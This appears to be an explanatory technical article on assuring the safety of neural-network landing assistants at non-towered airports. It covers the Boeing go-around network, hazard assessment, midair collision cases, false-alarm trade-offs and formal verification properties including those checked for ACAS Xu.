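# Neural network controllers for landing assistance at non-towered airports: safety assurance and formal verification

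## Landing without a control tower, and what a learned landing assistant does

A landing assistant is an onboard function that advises or commands an aircraft during approach and landing. Several recent designs contain a neural network, a mathematical function trained on examples instead of programmed with explicit rules. One proposed use is at non-towered airports, where no control tower is operating and pilots arrange their own spacing by rules, radio calls and sight. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (Vinodh Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies including Reliable Robotics, Merlin Labs and Ribbit are developing remotely piloted or fully autonomous aircraft, and that much of the industry's interest is in flying them from small, non-towered regional airports.

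Developers of a learned assistant have to show that it is safe, but the methods for showing this in ordinary aircraft software don't work well for neural networks. Much of the research on this problem therefore uses formal verification, which determines whether a system has a precisely stated property by proof or exhaustive search.

### How aircraft land without a controller

At a towered airport, a controller puts arriving aircraft in order and clears each one to land. Without a tower, pilots work out for themselves where they fit into the traffic pattern, a shared rectangular circuit with the runway on one of its long sides. An aircraft that takes off and stays in the pattern climbs straight ahead on the upwind leg, turns onto the crosswind leg, then flies back parallel to the runway on the downwind leg. Once past the runway, it turns onto the base leg and then onto final, lined up with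 the runway to land. All turns are to the left unless the airport publishes a right-hand pattern.

In its advisory circular *Non-Towered Airport Flight Operations* (2023), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, advises arriving pilots to reach pattern altitude before joining the pattern, take time to look over all of it, and enter the downwind leg at 45 degrees, opposite the runway's midpoint. The pilot holds that altitude at least until the aircraft is opposite the landing end of the runway, then turns onto the base leg once that end is about 45 degrees behind the wing.

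Much of this is only advice. US regulations specify the direction of turns but not how to enter the pattern. A pilot may legally fly straight in to land without joining the pattern, so other pilots have to expect it. The FAA discourages straight-in landings because they raise the risk of a midair collision, and the straight-in aircraft gets no priority.

Pilots also talk to each other on a common traffic advisory frequency. From about ten miles out, an arriving pilot should listen on it and announce call sign, position, altitude and intentions. In an example from Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues, the pilot of a Cherokee addresses Butler County traffic, reports three miles south of the field and announces a left downwind entry for runway 8. In many real calls, pilots leave out items or change their order, and the same aircraft may go by "N123AB", "Cessna 23AB" or just "Skyhawk". Some aircraft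 make no calls at all, since procedures at these airports generally do not require a two-way radio. The calls also do not set a landing order. The FAA tells pilots not to announce themselves as, for example, number three to land, because sequencing is a controller's job.

The calls and the pattern supplement every pilot's legal duty to see and avoid other aircraft. In an interview for *Only 10% of airports actually have air traffic control towers* (Montoya Bryan, 2025), Mike Ginter of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association compared this duty to driving. He said that drivers don't tell the police before setting off for the supermarket, but look both ways, signal and go.

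When two aircraft approach to land, the lower one has the right of way, but its pilot may not use the rule to cut in front of an aircraft already on final approach, or to overtake it. The regulation gives no distance for "cut in front", so pilots must use their judgement. This makes the rule difficult to write in a form that a computer can check.

If the spacing goes wrong, or something is on the runway, the pilot can go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again. The FAA recommends continuing straight ahead until past the far end of the runway while watching for traffic already in the pattern. A go-around is usually the cautious choice, but it uses fuel and time and puts a low, slow aircraft back into a pattern where others are flying.

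### How many airports have no tower

Published figures for the share of US airports with a control tower differ, mostly because they are based on different counts. FAA's *Air Traffic by the Numbers* (2025) lists 19,482 US airports, of which 5,146 are open to public use and 14,336 are private. It also lists 527 towers, 263 federal and 264 contract. That works out to a tower at about 10 percent of public-use airports, the share that Montoya Bryan reports, or at 2.7 percent of all airports.

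Other figures are harder to explain. Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues say that 92 percent of US airports, and 90 percent of the world's, are non-towered. One can reproduce the US figure by excluding the 121 federal towers that share a building with a radar approach facility and dividing the remaining 406 by the number of public-use airports to get the towered share, but this is a guess at its origin. Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026) say in *ASCENT* that about 4 percent of roughly 20,000 airports have towers. That would be about 800 towers, many more than the FAA lists.

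All these counts also leave out airports with part-time towers. Under the FAA definition, an airport becomes non-towered whenever its tower is not operating, so the number of non-towered airports rises every night. The FAA decides whether an airport warrants a tower by how busy it is, but an airport without one can still have regular traffic. Flying's *Why Don't All Airports Have Control Towers* gives the example of Rhinelander, Wisconsin, which has daily airline service.

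### Three jobs for a learned component

People use "landing assistant" for quite different functions, and evidence that one of them is safe carries over poorly to the others.

The simplest task for a learned landing assistant is deciding whether to go around. The network receives a few numbers about the ownship (the aircraft carrying the network) and an intruder (any other aircraft or vehicle the ownship must avoid). Its output leads to a command to continue or go around. It can err by letting the aircraft continue into a collision or by sending it around unnecessarily.

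A network that chooses an avoidance turn also works from a handful of numbers, but it selects a command such as hold course, turn gently left or turn hard right. Each turn changes the inputs the network receives a moment later, so a series of outputs that each look reasonable can still bring two aircraft together, for example if the command keeps switching between left and right. The best-studied networks of this type belong to versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

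Some networks work from camera images. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, study one that uses them to guide the aircraft down the approach. They write that a central difficulty is the lack of a mathematical model connecting the aircraft's position to the image the network receives. *Verification of semantic key point detection for aircraft pose estimation* (2023) covers a more modest arrangement that Boeing has worked on, in which networks help estimate the aircraft's position and orientation during landing. Daedalean built a camera-based landing system as a backup for GPS and other navigation aids, and the FAA published a study of it, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021). According to AVweb's summary (2022), the system identified both runways from its training and runways new to it in flight tests. These results are encouraging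 for finding runways, but they are not evidence that the system can detect traffic, and a system that only finds the runway can guide an aircraft onto one that is already in use.

Some light aircraft already carry a different kind of system, Garmin's Autoland. The FAA first certified it in 2020, on a single-engine Piper turboprop, for emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger presses a button, or the system activates itself. It then selects an airport, flies a GPS-guided approach, lands and shuts down the engine, broadcasting its intentions on the way. Engineers can write all of these steps as conventional software that compares runway lengths, weather and fuel, follows a path, and reduces power at a given height. None of the steps requires a neural network, so Autoland probably doesn't use one, though this is inferred from its function because Garmin keeps the code private.

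The larger difference is that an emergency system can announce itself and rely on other pilots to make room, because an aircraft in distress has the right of way over all other air traffic. An aircraft using an assistant for everyday landings does not have this priority.

### The Boeing landing assistant

Boeing developed a go-around network, small enough to describe almost completely, for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues examined the network with the verification tool Venus. Venus proved the network's decision stable around most of the situations they sampled and found exceptions around a few.

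The input, x, is a list of eight numbers: two map coordinates, a heading and a speed for the ownship, and the same four for one intruder. A neural network passes such a list through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums them, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. Boeing's hidden units, the ones between input and output, use the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, z), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one alone. The first 128 units read the eight inputs, a further 128 read the results of the first, and one output unit reads those:

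h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)

p = σ(w₃·h₂ + b₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

W₁, W₂ and w₃ are the weights, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the biases. The last function, the sigmoid σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and Boeing interprets the result p as the probability of a collision. The network has 17,793 weights and biases in total.

Training sets these weights. It typically starts from random values, compares the network's output with the right answer on many examples, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Boeing's examples came from simulated landings. Each is a snapshot of the eight numbers, labeled 1 if its run ended in a collision and 0 if it did not, so a snapshot from early in a run carries the same label as one from the last second. At best, p estimates how often runs that pass through a given state end in collision in Boeing's simulator, which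 may not be close to the frequency at a real airport.

In operation, the assistant scores each intruder on the ground separately and commands a go-around, which the study calls a rejection, if any score exceeds a threshold λ. The analysis uses λ = 0.75. Because the sigmoid is strictly increasing, a score exceeds 0.75 exactly when the final sum passed to the sigmoid exceeds ln 3, about 1.10.

Kouvaros and colleagues do not explain how Boeing chose the 0.75 threshold. If p were a true probability and the decision final, the threshold would make sense only if a needless go-around were three times as bad as a missed collision, since the two risks balance where p/(1 − p) = 3. Presumably Boeing does not believe that. More charitably, "continue" may be provisional, because the assistant can score the traffic again moments later and still reject the landing, and p may work more as a warning score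 than as a calibrated probability.

The eight inputs also omit altitude, rate of turn and radio calls. Because the network scores intruders one at a time, it cannot represent a truck that swerves onto the runway to avoid another truck.

The simulator behind the training data is a lightweight Python program that covers a flat square of 10 by 10 kilometres. The ownship follows the dynamics of a Cessna 208 Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop whose response to the controls depends on airspeed and altitude, among other things. Intruders are ground vehicles, modelled much more simply as massless "Dubins cars", points that move in the direction they face and can turn only so sharply. A standard feedback controller steers aircraft and vehicles along lists of waypoints, with some added noise to make the paths look natural. Boeing could script scenarios or use a probabilistic model to randomise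 an intruder's path, including paths that break the traffic rules. Those paths matter because a network trained only on vehicles that follow the rules would have been unlikely to learn to recognise one that breaks them.

The study presents the assistant as collision avoidance for non-towered airports, where the familiar worry is other aircraft, but its simulator imitates avoiding collisions on the ground while landing. The study can therefore treat a rejected landing as guaranteeing safe vertical separation, because climbing puts height between the aircraft and an obstacle such as a truck. The same climb does not guarantee separation from another aircraft in the pattern, and the training data contain no such encounter.

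### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

Regulators approve conventional airborne software largely on the basis of written records. Under DO-178C, the standard that US and European regulators accept, developers write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. Reviewers check the code against the requirements. Testers derive tests from the same requirements and measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercised. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

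The program that evaluates Boeing's network could go through this process without much trouble, since it is only a few lines of multiplication, addition and max. But the same lines could evaluate a network that recognises handwriting. The 17,793 numbers in Boeing's network make it a landing assistant, and those do not trace to requirements. For example, no single weight or unit would implement a requirement to command a go-around when a vehicle will be on the runway at touchdown. Training set all the weights together, and each one influences the output across a huge range of situations, so a reviewer could read every weight and still not know whether the aircraft will go around.

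Structural coverage, by contrast, is too easy to achieve, because a single snapshot runs every line of the program. Testers could be stricter and treat each ReLU as a branch, on when its sum is positive and off otherwise, but a modest batch of varied snapshots would probably switch most of the 256 hidden units both on and off. The network's behaviour depends on the combination of units that are on, since each combination makes the final sum a linear function of the eight inputs, generally a different one. The first layer alone can divide the input space into as many as 1.5 trillion regions, each with its own pattern of on and off units, and the second layer divides those further.

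So a network could pass with full coverage and still keep p near zero in some untested situations, between the tested snapshots, where a vehicle is about to enter the runway. Reviewers of conventional code can often spot an unintended function because some lines serve no requirement, but a network would encode that function in the same weights as the intended one, leaving no separate part for them to find.

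## Defining the operation and its hazards

An error in Boeing's network matters only if the aircraft can encounter the situation that triggers it, and its severity depends on what happens next. Before verifying anything, developers therefore have to state the conditions in which the assistant may operate and work out what harm each kind of failure could cause under those conditions.

### Where the assistant may operate

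An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which a system should work. Under draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), developers should define an ODD for every learned component, but they can choose how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method developed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

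Developers first describe in plain language who will use the system and how, including scenarios outside its limits. They turn this description into a table of conditions for the whole system, marking each condition as included or excluded and giving its range. They then break the system into functions, identify those a network performs, and write a more detailed table for the network alone. EASA uses the term ODD only for the network's table and calls the system's table an operational domain. The network's table also records which sensor supplies each quantity and how its values are distributed, because accuracy measured on one mix of situations may not hold on another.

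Werner and colleagues tried the method on PYCASX, a Python collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large lookup tables. Their operational design domain (ODD) for its horizontal-turn network has 16 attributes, compared with six in an earlier ODD for the same use. The earlier ODD did not specify the type of aircraft, so the training data could have included helicopters.

The method carries over to landing better than the specific values do. PYCASX operates in controlled airspace between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, with at most 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile. Four aircraft in a traffic pattern measuring two nautical miles by three would be about eleven times as dense. PYCASX also requires an aircraft that can climb at 2,000 feet per minute, roughly twice a Grand Caravan's rate, and a pilot who responds without delay. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz,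 Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, allows pilots five seconds to respond.

A first draft for a landing assistant might look like this, with invented values:

| Condition | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Cessna 208, within landing weight limits, pilot aboard | Other types; any emergency |
| Airport | One paved runway, no working tower | Crossing runways |
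| Weather | Daylight, visibility of at least 5 miles, crosswind up to 15 knots | Icing, thunderstorms |
| Traffic density | Up to three other aircraft in the pattern and two vehicles on the field | Anything busier |
| Sensors | GPS, position-broadcast receiver and radar, all working | Loss of any of them |
| Intruders that broadcast no position | Those the radar can detect at 2 miles | None |

The last row is the hardest to satisfy. Werner and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring every intruder to carry ADS-B, equipment that regularly broadcasts an aircraft's position. US rules require it mainly around the busiest airports and above 10,000 feet, so aircraft can legally use most non-towered airports without it. Katz and colleagues point out that gliders and ultralights may not even have a transponder, the older device that replies to radar.

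A developer could exclude silent intruders from the ODD, but Werner and colleagues' method requires the system to be off whenever an excluded condition occurs. An assistant with only an ADS-B receiver could not comply because it cannot detect aircraft that aren't transmitting, so the exclusion would not protect anyone.

Similarly, Kouvaros and colleagues do not name a sensor that would supply Boeing's network with the ground vehicle's position, heading and speed at a real airport.

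Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their tables cannot express limits that depend on each other. Landing has many such limits. For example, 100 knots may be normal on the downwind leg and too fast over the runway threshold, but a single speed range has to allow it in both places.

### The collision record

Airliners now collide in flight about once in 650 million flight hours. Katz and colleagues say this rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970. Most airliners have both a controller and TCAS to help keep them apart. Light aircraft at non-towered airports often have neither, and investigators still report collisions there.

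In August 2026, a Cessna 150 and a state police helicopter collided near Carlisle Airport in Pennsylvania, killing the Cessna's pilot. The two pilots had been in radio contact, according to Flying's *NTSB: Radio Contact Established Before Fatal Pennsylvania Midair Collision*. Preliminary information reported by Flying suggests that an aerobatic aircraft turning onto final approach at Fort Morgan, Colorado, hit a Cessna 172 that was flying straight in.

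These cases show how collisions happen, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require a count of approaches, and *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-towered airports typically lack the equipment to log flights.

In July 2025, two Cessnas collided near Steinbach, Manitoba, killing two student pilots who were each flying alone. Canadian Aviator's *Crowded Circuit Led to Mid-Air Collision* (2026) summarises the report that Canada's Transportation Safety Board released in October 2026. Four aircraft were in the pattern. All were making radio calls, but none gave their distance from the runway on final. When the two Cessnas were one mile out, radar showed the Cessna 172 about 100 feet directly above the Cessna 152. They touched briefly. The pilot of the 152 then applied full power, which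 pitched it up into the 172, and the aircraft became entangled and fell.

Investigators concluded that the accident showed the limits of see-and-avoid and the importance of listening to other pilots' calls (Kitching, 2026, *Multiple safety concerns in final report on fatal 2025 mid-air collision*). Both types of Cessna have the wing above the cabin, where it can block the lower pilot's view of an aircraft overhead, and the upper aircraft's structure can block its pilot's view of the one below.

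To help, an assistant would have needed the altitude of both aircraft. Boeing's eight inputs would be the same whether the 172 was 100 or 1,000 feet above. The assistant would also have needed the other aircraft's position early enough to act on it, from a broadcast or a sensor that covers the airspace above and below. The accident happened in uncontrolled airspace, where even Canada's planned expansion of its ADS-B rules would not have applied, according to Canadian Aviator.

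Above all, the assistant would have had to identify the safe direction to maneuver. A go-around also begins with full power, so a late go-around command to the lower aircraft could have caused the same fatal pitch-up.

After the accident, the flight school limited the pattern to three aircraft and required pilots to give their distance when they announce final. An assistant's ODD could include the same traffic limit, though someone would still have to enforce it on visiting pilots.

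### What can go wrong with the Boeing assistant

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways a function can fail and rate the worst effect they can reasonably expect from each. Aviation uses four main grades of severity. A catastrophic failure would probably kill several people and destroy the aircraft. A hazardous one could seriously injure or kill a few occupants, or leave very little safety margin. A major failure significantly reduces the margin or adds to the crew's workload, and a minor one has only a slight effect.

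Kouvaros and colleagues do not include a hazard assessment for the landing assistant. The ratings below are an illustrative attempt at one.

| Failure | What happens | With an attentive pilot | With no pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed conflict | All scores stay at or below 0.75 while a vehicle enters the runway | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Late go-around | A score passes 0.75 when the aircraft is too low and slow to clear the vehicle | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
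| Needless go-around | A score passes 0.75 with the runway clear | Minor | Major |
| Loss of function, with a warning | The assistant stops scoring traffic | Minor | Hazardous |

The late go-around gets the worst rating even with a pilot aboard because it can be worse than no command. An aircraft that has landed and is braking might stop short of a truck or hit it slowly, while one that accelerates to take off again could hit it at flying speed. Boeing's rule does not account for the runway remaining. The network also does not receive altitude, so it can only infer from position and speed whether the aircraft has touched down.

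Loss of function is fairly harmless if the pilot knows about it and looks out of the window instead. But if the output freezes at a low value without a warning, the pilot may keep relying on it and miss a conflict.

The severity rating determines two requirements. One is the highest acceptable probability of the failure per flight hour. The other is the design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorous development must be. FAA guidance varies both with the size of the aircraft. The table gives the usual values for a primary system, from advisory circulars 25.1309-1B for large aircraft and 23.1309-1E for small ones:

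| Severity | Large airliner | Grand Caravan | Light single with a piston engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹, DAL A | 10⁻⁸, DAL B | 10⁻⁶, DAL C |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷, DAL B | 10⁻⁷, DAL C | 10⁻⁵, DAL C |
| Major | 10⁻⁵, DAL C | 10⁻⁵, DAL C | 10⁻⁴, DAL C |

Minor failures get DAL D, and failures with no effect on safety get E. The FAA accepts higher failure probabilities on light aircraft partly because pilot error causes many more of their accidents than equipment failure does, and stricter rules could make useful safety equipment too expensive to install.

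Engineers normally apply the probabilities to hardware, which wears out and breaks at measurable rates. For conventional software, they rely on the DAL instead of assigning a failure rate. Like conventional software, a neural network gives the same wrong answer every time it gets the same input, but engineers can still ask how often an aircraft will meet inputs that produce wrong answers.

Suppose that a missed conflict is catastrophic, each flight lasts an hour and ends in one landing, and one approach in 10,000 involves a real conflict. To meet the Grand Caravan's target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the network could miss at most 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴ of conflicts, or one in 10,000. If a pilot independently caught nine in ten of the conflicts it missed, the network could miss up to one in 1,000. The Boeing study cannot show whether the network comes close to either figure, because the network had already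 correctly predicted all 50 collision cases chosen for analysis.

### Does a go-around guarantee separation?

The Boeing study assumes that a rejected landing guarantees vertical separation. That is reasonable for a truck on the runway, provided the aircraft starts climbing early enough, but two US accidents show how the assumption can fail when the conflict is with another aircraft.

At Watsonville, California, in 2022, a Cessna 152 was flying the pattern while a faster, twin-engine Cessna 340 approached straight in. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. The 340's pilot announced his position ten miles out and again at three miles. The 152's pilot then reported turning onto base. About 19 seconds later, the 340's pilot said he was a mile from the airport and looking for the 152. The 152's pilot replied that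 he could see the 340 behind him. About 13 seconds after that, he announced that he was going around because the 340 was coming at him "pretty quick". The aircraft collided about 150 feet above the ground, killing all three people aboard them.

The 340 had maintained about 180 knots, covering a nautical mile every 20 seconds. The FAA handbook that the NTSB quotes gives typical pattern speeds of 80 to 90 knots for high-performance aircraft with retractable landing gear. The NTSB attributed the accident to the 340 pilot's failure to see and avoid the 152. The 152's go-around probably did not cause the collision, but it did not prevent it. Climbing straight ahead would have left the 152 in front of the much faster 340.

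According to KGUN 9's *NTSB releases preliminary report on fatal mid-air plane crash in Marana*, a Cessna 172 was taking off again after a landing at Marana, Arizona, in February 2025 when its instructor heard the pilot of a Lancair announce a go-around. The Lancair then struck the Cessna from behind at about 150 feet, and both people in the Lancair died. A landing assistant that checked only whether the runway was clear could have ordered the same go-around.

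A go-around is also demanding to fly. The pilot adds full power close to the ground, at low speed, with the aircraft set up for landing, and must keep the nose from rising so far that the wings stall.

A radio call can sometimes resolve a conflict without a go-around. Darrell and colleagues describe a case at Half Moon Bay, California, in which one aircraft turned in ahead of another that was two miles out on final. The pilot on final warned that they would have to go around if the other aircraft did not get out of the way. It moved off to the right, and the aircraft on final continued its approach. An assistant that can only continue or reject an approach could not have resolved the conflict this way.

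The analysis could assume that a go-around separates the aircraft from ground vehicles if it begins above a stated height, and from other aircraft only if the climb path is clear. Counting every rejected landing as safe would be less defensible, because an assistant that rejected every landing would then have a perfect record.

### False alarms when real conflicts are rare

Suppose, for illustration, that one approach in 10,000 involves a real conflict, and that an assistant detects every conflict but also orders a go-around on 1 percent of safe approaches. In 10,000 approaches, it will order one necessary go-around and about 100 needless ones, so only about one in 101 of its go-around commands is justified.

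Pilots who see a hundred false alarms for each real one may start to ignore the commands. Katz and colleagues warn that nuisance alerts can reduce trust in this way, and report that TCAS has issued many of them in busy airspace around airports.

The needless go-arounds also carry risk. If the pilot would have missed every conflict, the assistant prevents one collision per 10,000 approaches and does more good than harm as long as fewer than one needless go-around in 100 ends in a comparable accident, which should be easy to achieve. But if the pilot would have caught 99 percent of the conflicts anyway, the assistant prevents only one collision per million approaches and still causes about 10,000 needless go-arounds. It then does more good than harm only if fewer than one in 10,000 of those go-arounds ends in a comparable accident, which is much harder to be sure of.

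The 1 percent in this example applies to a whole approach, but Boeing's assistant can score the traffic many times during the descent. If it made 20 independent checks, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it would reject 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, of safe approaches. Successive scores are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but developers still need to measure errors per approach as well as per snapshot.

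The rarity of conflicts also affects what a score of 0.75 means. Kouvaros and colleagues do not report what share of Boeing's training examples came from runs that ended in collision. If half did, and the network learned those frequencies perfectly, a score of 0.75 would mean that the situation was three times as common in collision runs as in safe ones. If the real odds of a collision were 1 to 9,999, the chance of a collision in that situation would be about 3 in 10,000.

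Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold λ. Any situation that scores above 0.9 also scores above 0.75, so a higher λ can remove go-arounds but never add one for the same set of scores. Some of those it removes will be necessary. The error rates below are invented, and the counts are for a million approaches with 100 real conflicts:

| λ | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Needless go-arounds | Missed conflicts |
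|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2% | about 30,000 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | about 10,000 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.2% | 15% | about 2,000 | 15 |

Raising λ from 0.50 to 0.75 avoids about 6,700 needless go-arounds for each additional missed conflict. Raising it further to 0.90 avoids only 800 per additional missed conflict. Whether either increase is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a go-around is at that airport and how many of the missed conflicts the pilot would catch.

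None of these settings meets the limit of one miss in 10,000 calculated for the Grand Caravan. Even at λ = 0.50, the invented network misses 200 times as many conflicts as that limit allows. Lowering λ further would reduce the misses but cause even more unnecessary go-arounds, so the developer would probably need a better network or an independent safeguard as well.

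## Writing the requirements as properties a tool can check

A pilot would understand a requirement to go around when a vehicle will be on the runway at touchdown. A verification tool cannot check it until someone has expressed "vehicle", "runway" and "will be" in terms of the network's eight inputs and one output. The result usually has the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. An input in X whose output lies outside Y is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the property. Verification tools search for one. In the formulation that Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, teaches, a query combines the condition on the input with the opposite of the condition on the output. If no input satisfies both, the property holds for all of X, including the infinitely many inputs that nobody has tested.

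Most tools work with linear conditions, such as an upper and lower limit on each input. Choosing the input set X is harder than writing the output condition, which is already linear in Boeing's case. A go-around means g(x) > ln 3, where g(x) is the network's final sum before the sigmoid.

### Properties of a single decision

Local robustness requires the decision to stay the same for every input within a distance ε of a chosen input x₀. If the assistant correctly rejects the landing at x₀, the property is

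for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all eight i, g(x) > ln 3

and if it correctly continues, the condition becomes g(x) ≤ ln 3. All eight numbers can change at once, so X is an eight-dimensional box around x₀. For the landing assistant, this means that small errors in the measured positions, headings and speeds must not turn a go-around into a landing. Developers can write the property without knowing anything about flying, but it also proves little by itself, since a network that wrongly continues at x₀ can be perfectly robust there.

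Aviation engineers use the words differently. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises a draft standard in which "stability" concerns small changes around training points and "robustness" concerns inputs near the edge of the ODD.

Sensitivity to one input is a narrower version, in which seven inputs keep their values and only the k-th changes:

for every x with |xₖ − x₀ₖ| ≤ ε and xᵢ = x₀ᵢ for every other i, g(x) > ln 3

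Kouvaros and colleagues use the single-input check to represent the failure of one sensor, such as a wrong reading of the vehicle's speed, which they consider more realistic than every sensor failing together. A network that passes the full check at some ε also passes all eight single-input checks at the same ε, so the single-input checks are most useful when the full check fails and the developer wants to know which input is responsible.

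Monotonicity requires the output to move only one way as one input grows. Suppose a vehicle is standing on the runway beyond the touchdown point. If it were farther down the runway, the aircraft would have more room to stop, so the score should not be higher. With xₖ as the vehicle's position along the runway, the property is

for all x and x′ in X, if xₖ ≤ x′ₖ and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every other i, then g(x) ≥ g(x′)

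No such rule can be written for the vehicle's speed, because a faster truck might reach the runway at the same time as the aircraft or cross it well before the aircraft arrives.

Checking monotonicity involves comparing two inputs, so the tool has to analyse two linked copies of the network. The same applies to global robustness, which requires any two sufficiently close inputs to give similar outputs, wherever they lie. Reluplex, the verification tool that Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper of the same name, could prove global robustness only for small networks. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is no longer confined to a small box of inputs.

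A region rule states the correct decision for a whole class of situations. If R is the set of inputs in which the aircraft is on short final and a vehicle is standing on the runway, the rule is

for every x in R, g(x) > ln 3

R can be far larger than the box in a robustness check, and it doesn't have to be centred on an example from the simulator. But to write the rule, someone has to know what the aircraft should do everywhere in R.

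### Properties of a whole landing

The remaining properties concern the flight that results from many decisions. Let s₀ be the initial state of the aircraft and traffic, including variables the network does not receive, such as altitude. At each step, the network issues a command, the aircraft and traffic move, and the state changes from sₜ to sₜ₊₁.

Minimum separation requires the aircraft to stay out of a set of conflict states C:

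for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ T, sₜ is not in C

where S₀ is the set of permitted starting states and T is a time limit. In a study of vertical avoidance, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, count a near midair collision whenever an intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. That definition would not work on the ground. An aircraft waiting beside a runway can be well within 500 feet of one landing on it, so an ordinary landing would count as a conflict. A landing assistant probably needs at least two definitions, one for traffic in the air and one for anything on or entering the runway.

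Reaching the runway without conflict also rules out an assistant that never lands. With L as the set of states in which the aircraft has landed safely, the property is

for every s₀ in S₀, there is a t ≤ T such that sₜ is in L and sᵤ is not in C for any u ≤ t

Developers may also want a separate limit on go-arounds. The natural wording, that the aircraft eventually lands, is awkward because no finite flight can refute it: after ten go-arounds, the eleventh approach might succeed. Kouvaros and colleagues point out that checking unlimited-time properties of this kind is often undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, so tools usually check a bounded number of steps. A bounded version, with N as the number of go-arounds before landing, is

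for every s₀ in S₀, the aircraft lands within time T and N ≤ k

Fuel gives an obvious limit T on the time to land. But if a truck has broken down on the runway, the controller is right to go around repeatedly or leave for another airport. The limit should therefore apply only when the runway and the approach are clear. For example, the property could require a landing on the first approach that stays clear throughout.

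All three properties depend on what the model assumes about other traffic. No controller can guarantee separation from an intruder that may chase the aircraft at any speed. But if the model assumes that every pilot obeys the rules, the proof doesn't cover pilots who break them, and those are the most important ones to cover.

### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

The best-known written properties for an aircraft network are those for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used optimisation to calculate the best advice for a large grid of encounters and stored the results in a lookup table. The table exceeded 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

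The table has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advice. The researchers trained a separate network for each combination of nine time values and five values of the previous advice, 45 in all. Each network takes the other five inputs, has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

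Earlier developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. To cover the inputs between them, Katz and colleagues checked these ten properties with Reluplex:

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | Held on 41 networks, no answer in time on 4 |
| 2 | As in 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst advice | Failed on 35 of 36 |
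| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, approaching | Not clear of conflict | Held on all 42 tested |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship flies | Not clear of conflict | Held on all 42 tested |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Held on 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Held on 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | No answer in time on 1 |
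| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Failed on 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice weak right | Strong left | Held on 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advice strong left | Clear of conflict | Held on 1 |

Property 3 is a region rule. It covers cases where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and pointing almost directly at the ownship. The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds, the aircraft close the distance in less than a second, and even a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The proof is useful because it rules out an absurd output, but it does not rule out advice that comes too late.

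Property 8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, with 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost. The network has just advised a weak left turn, and the property requires it to either continue that advice or indicate that the conflict is over. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. The lookup table's advice for that input differed from the network's. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network because of it.

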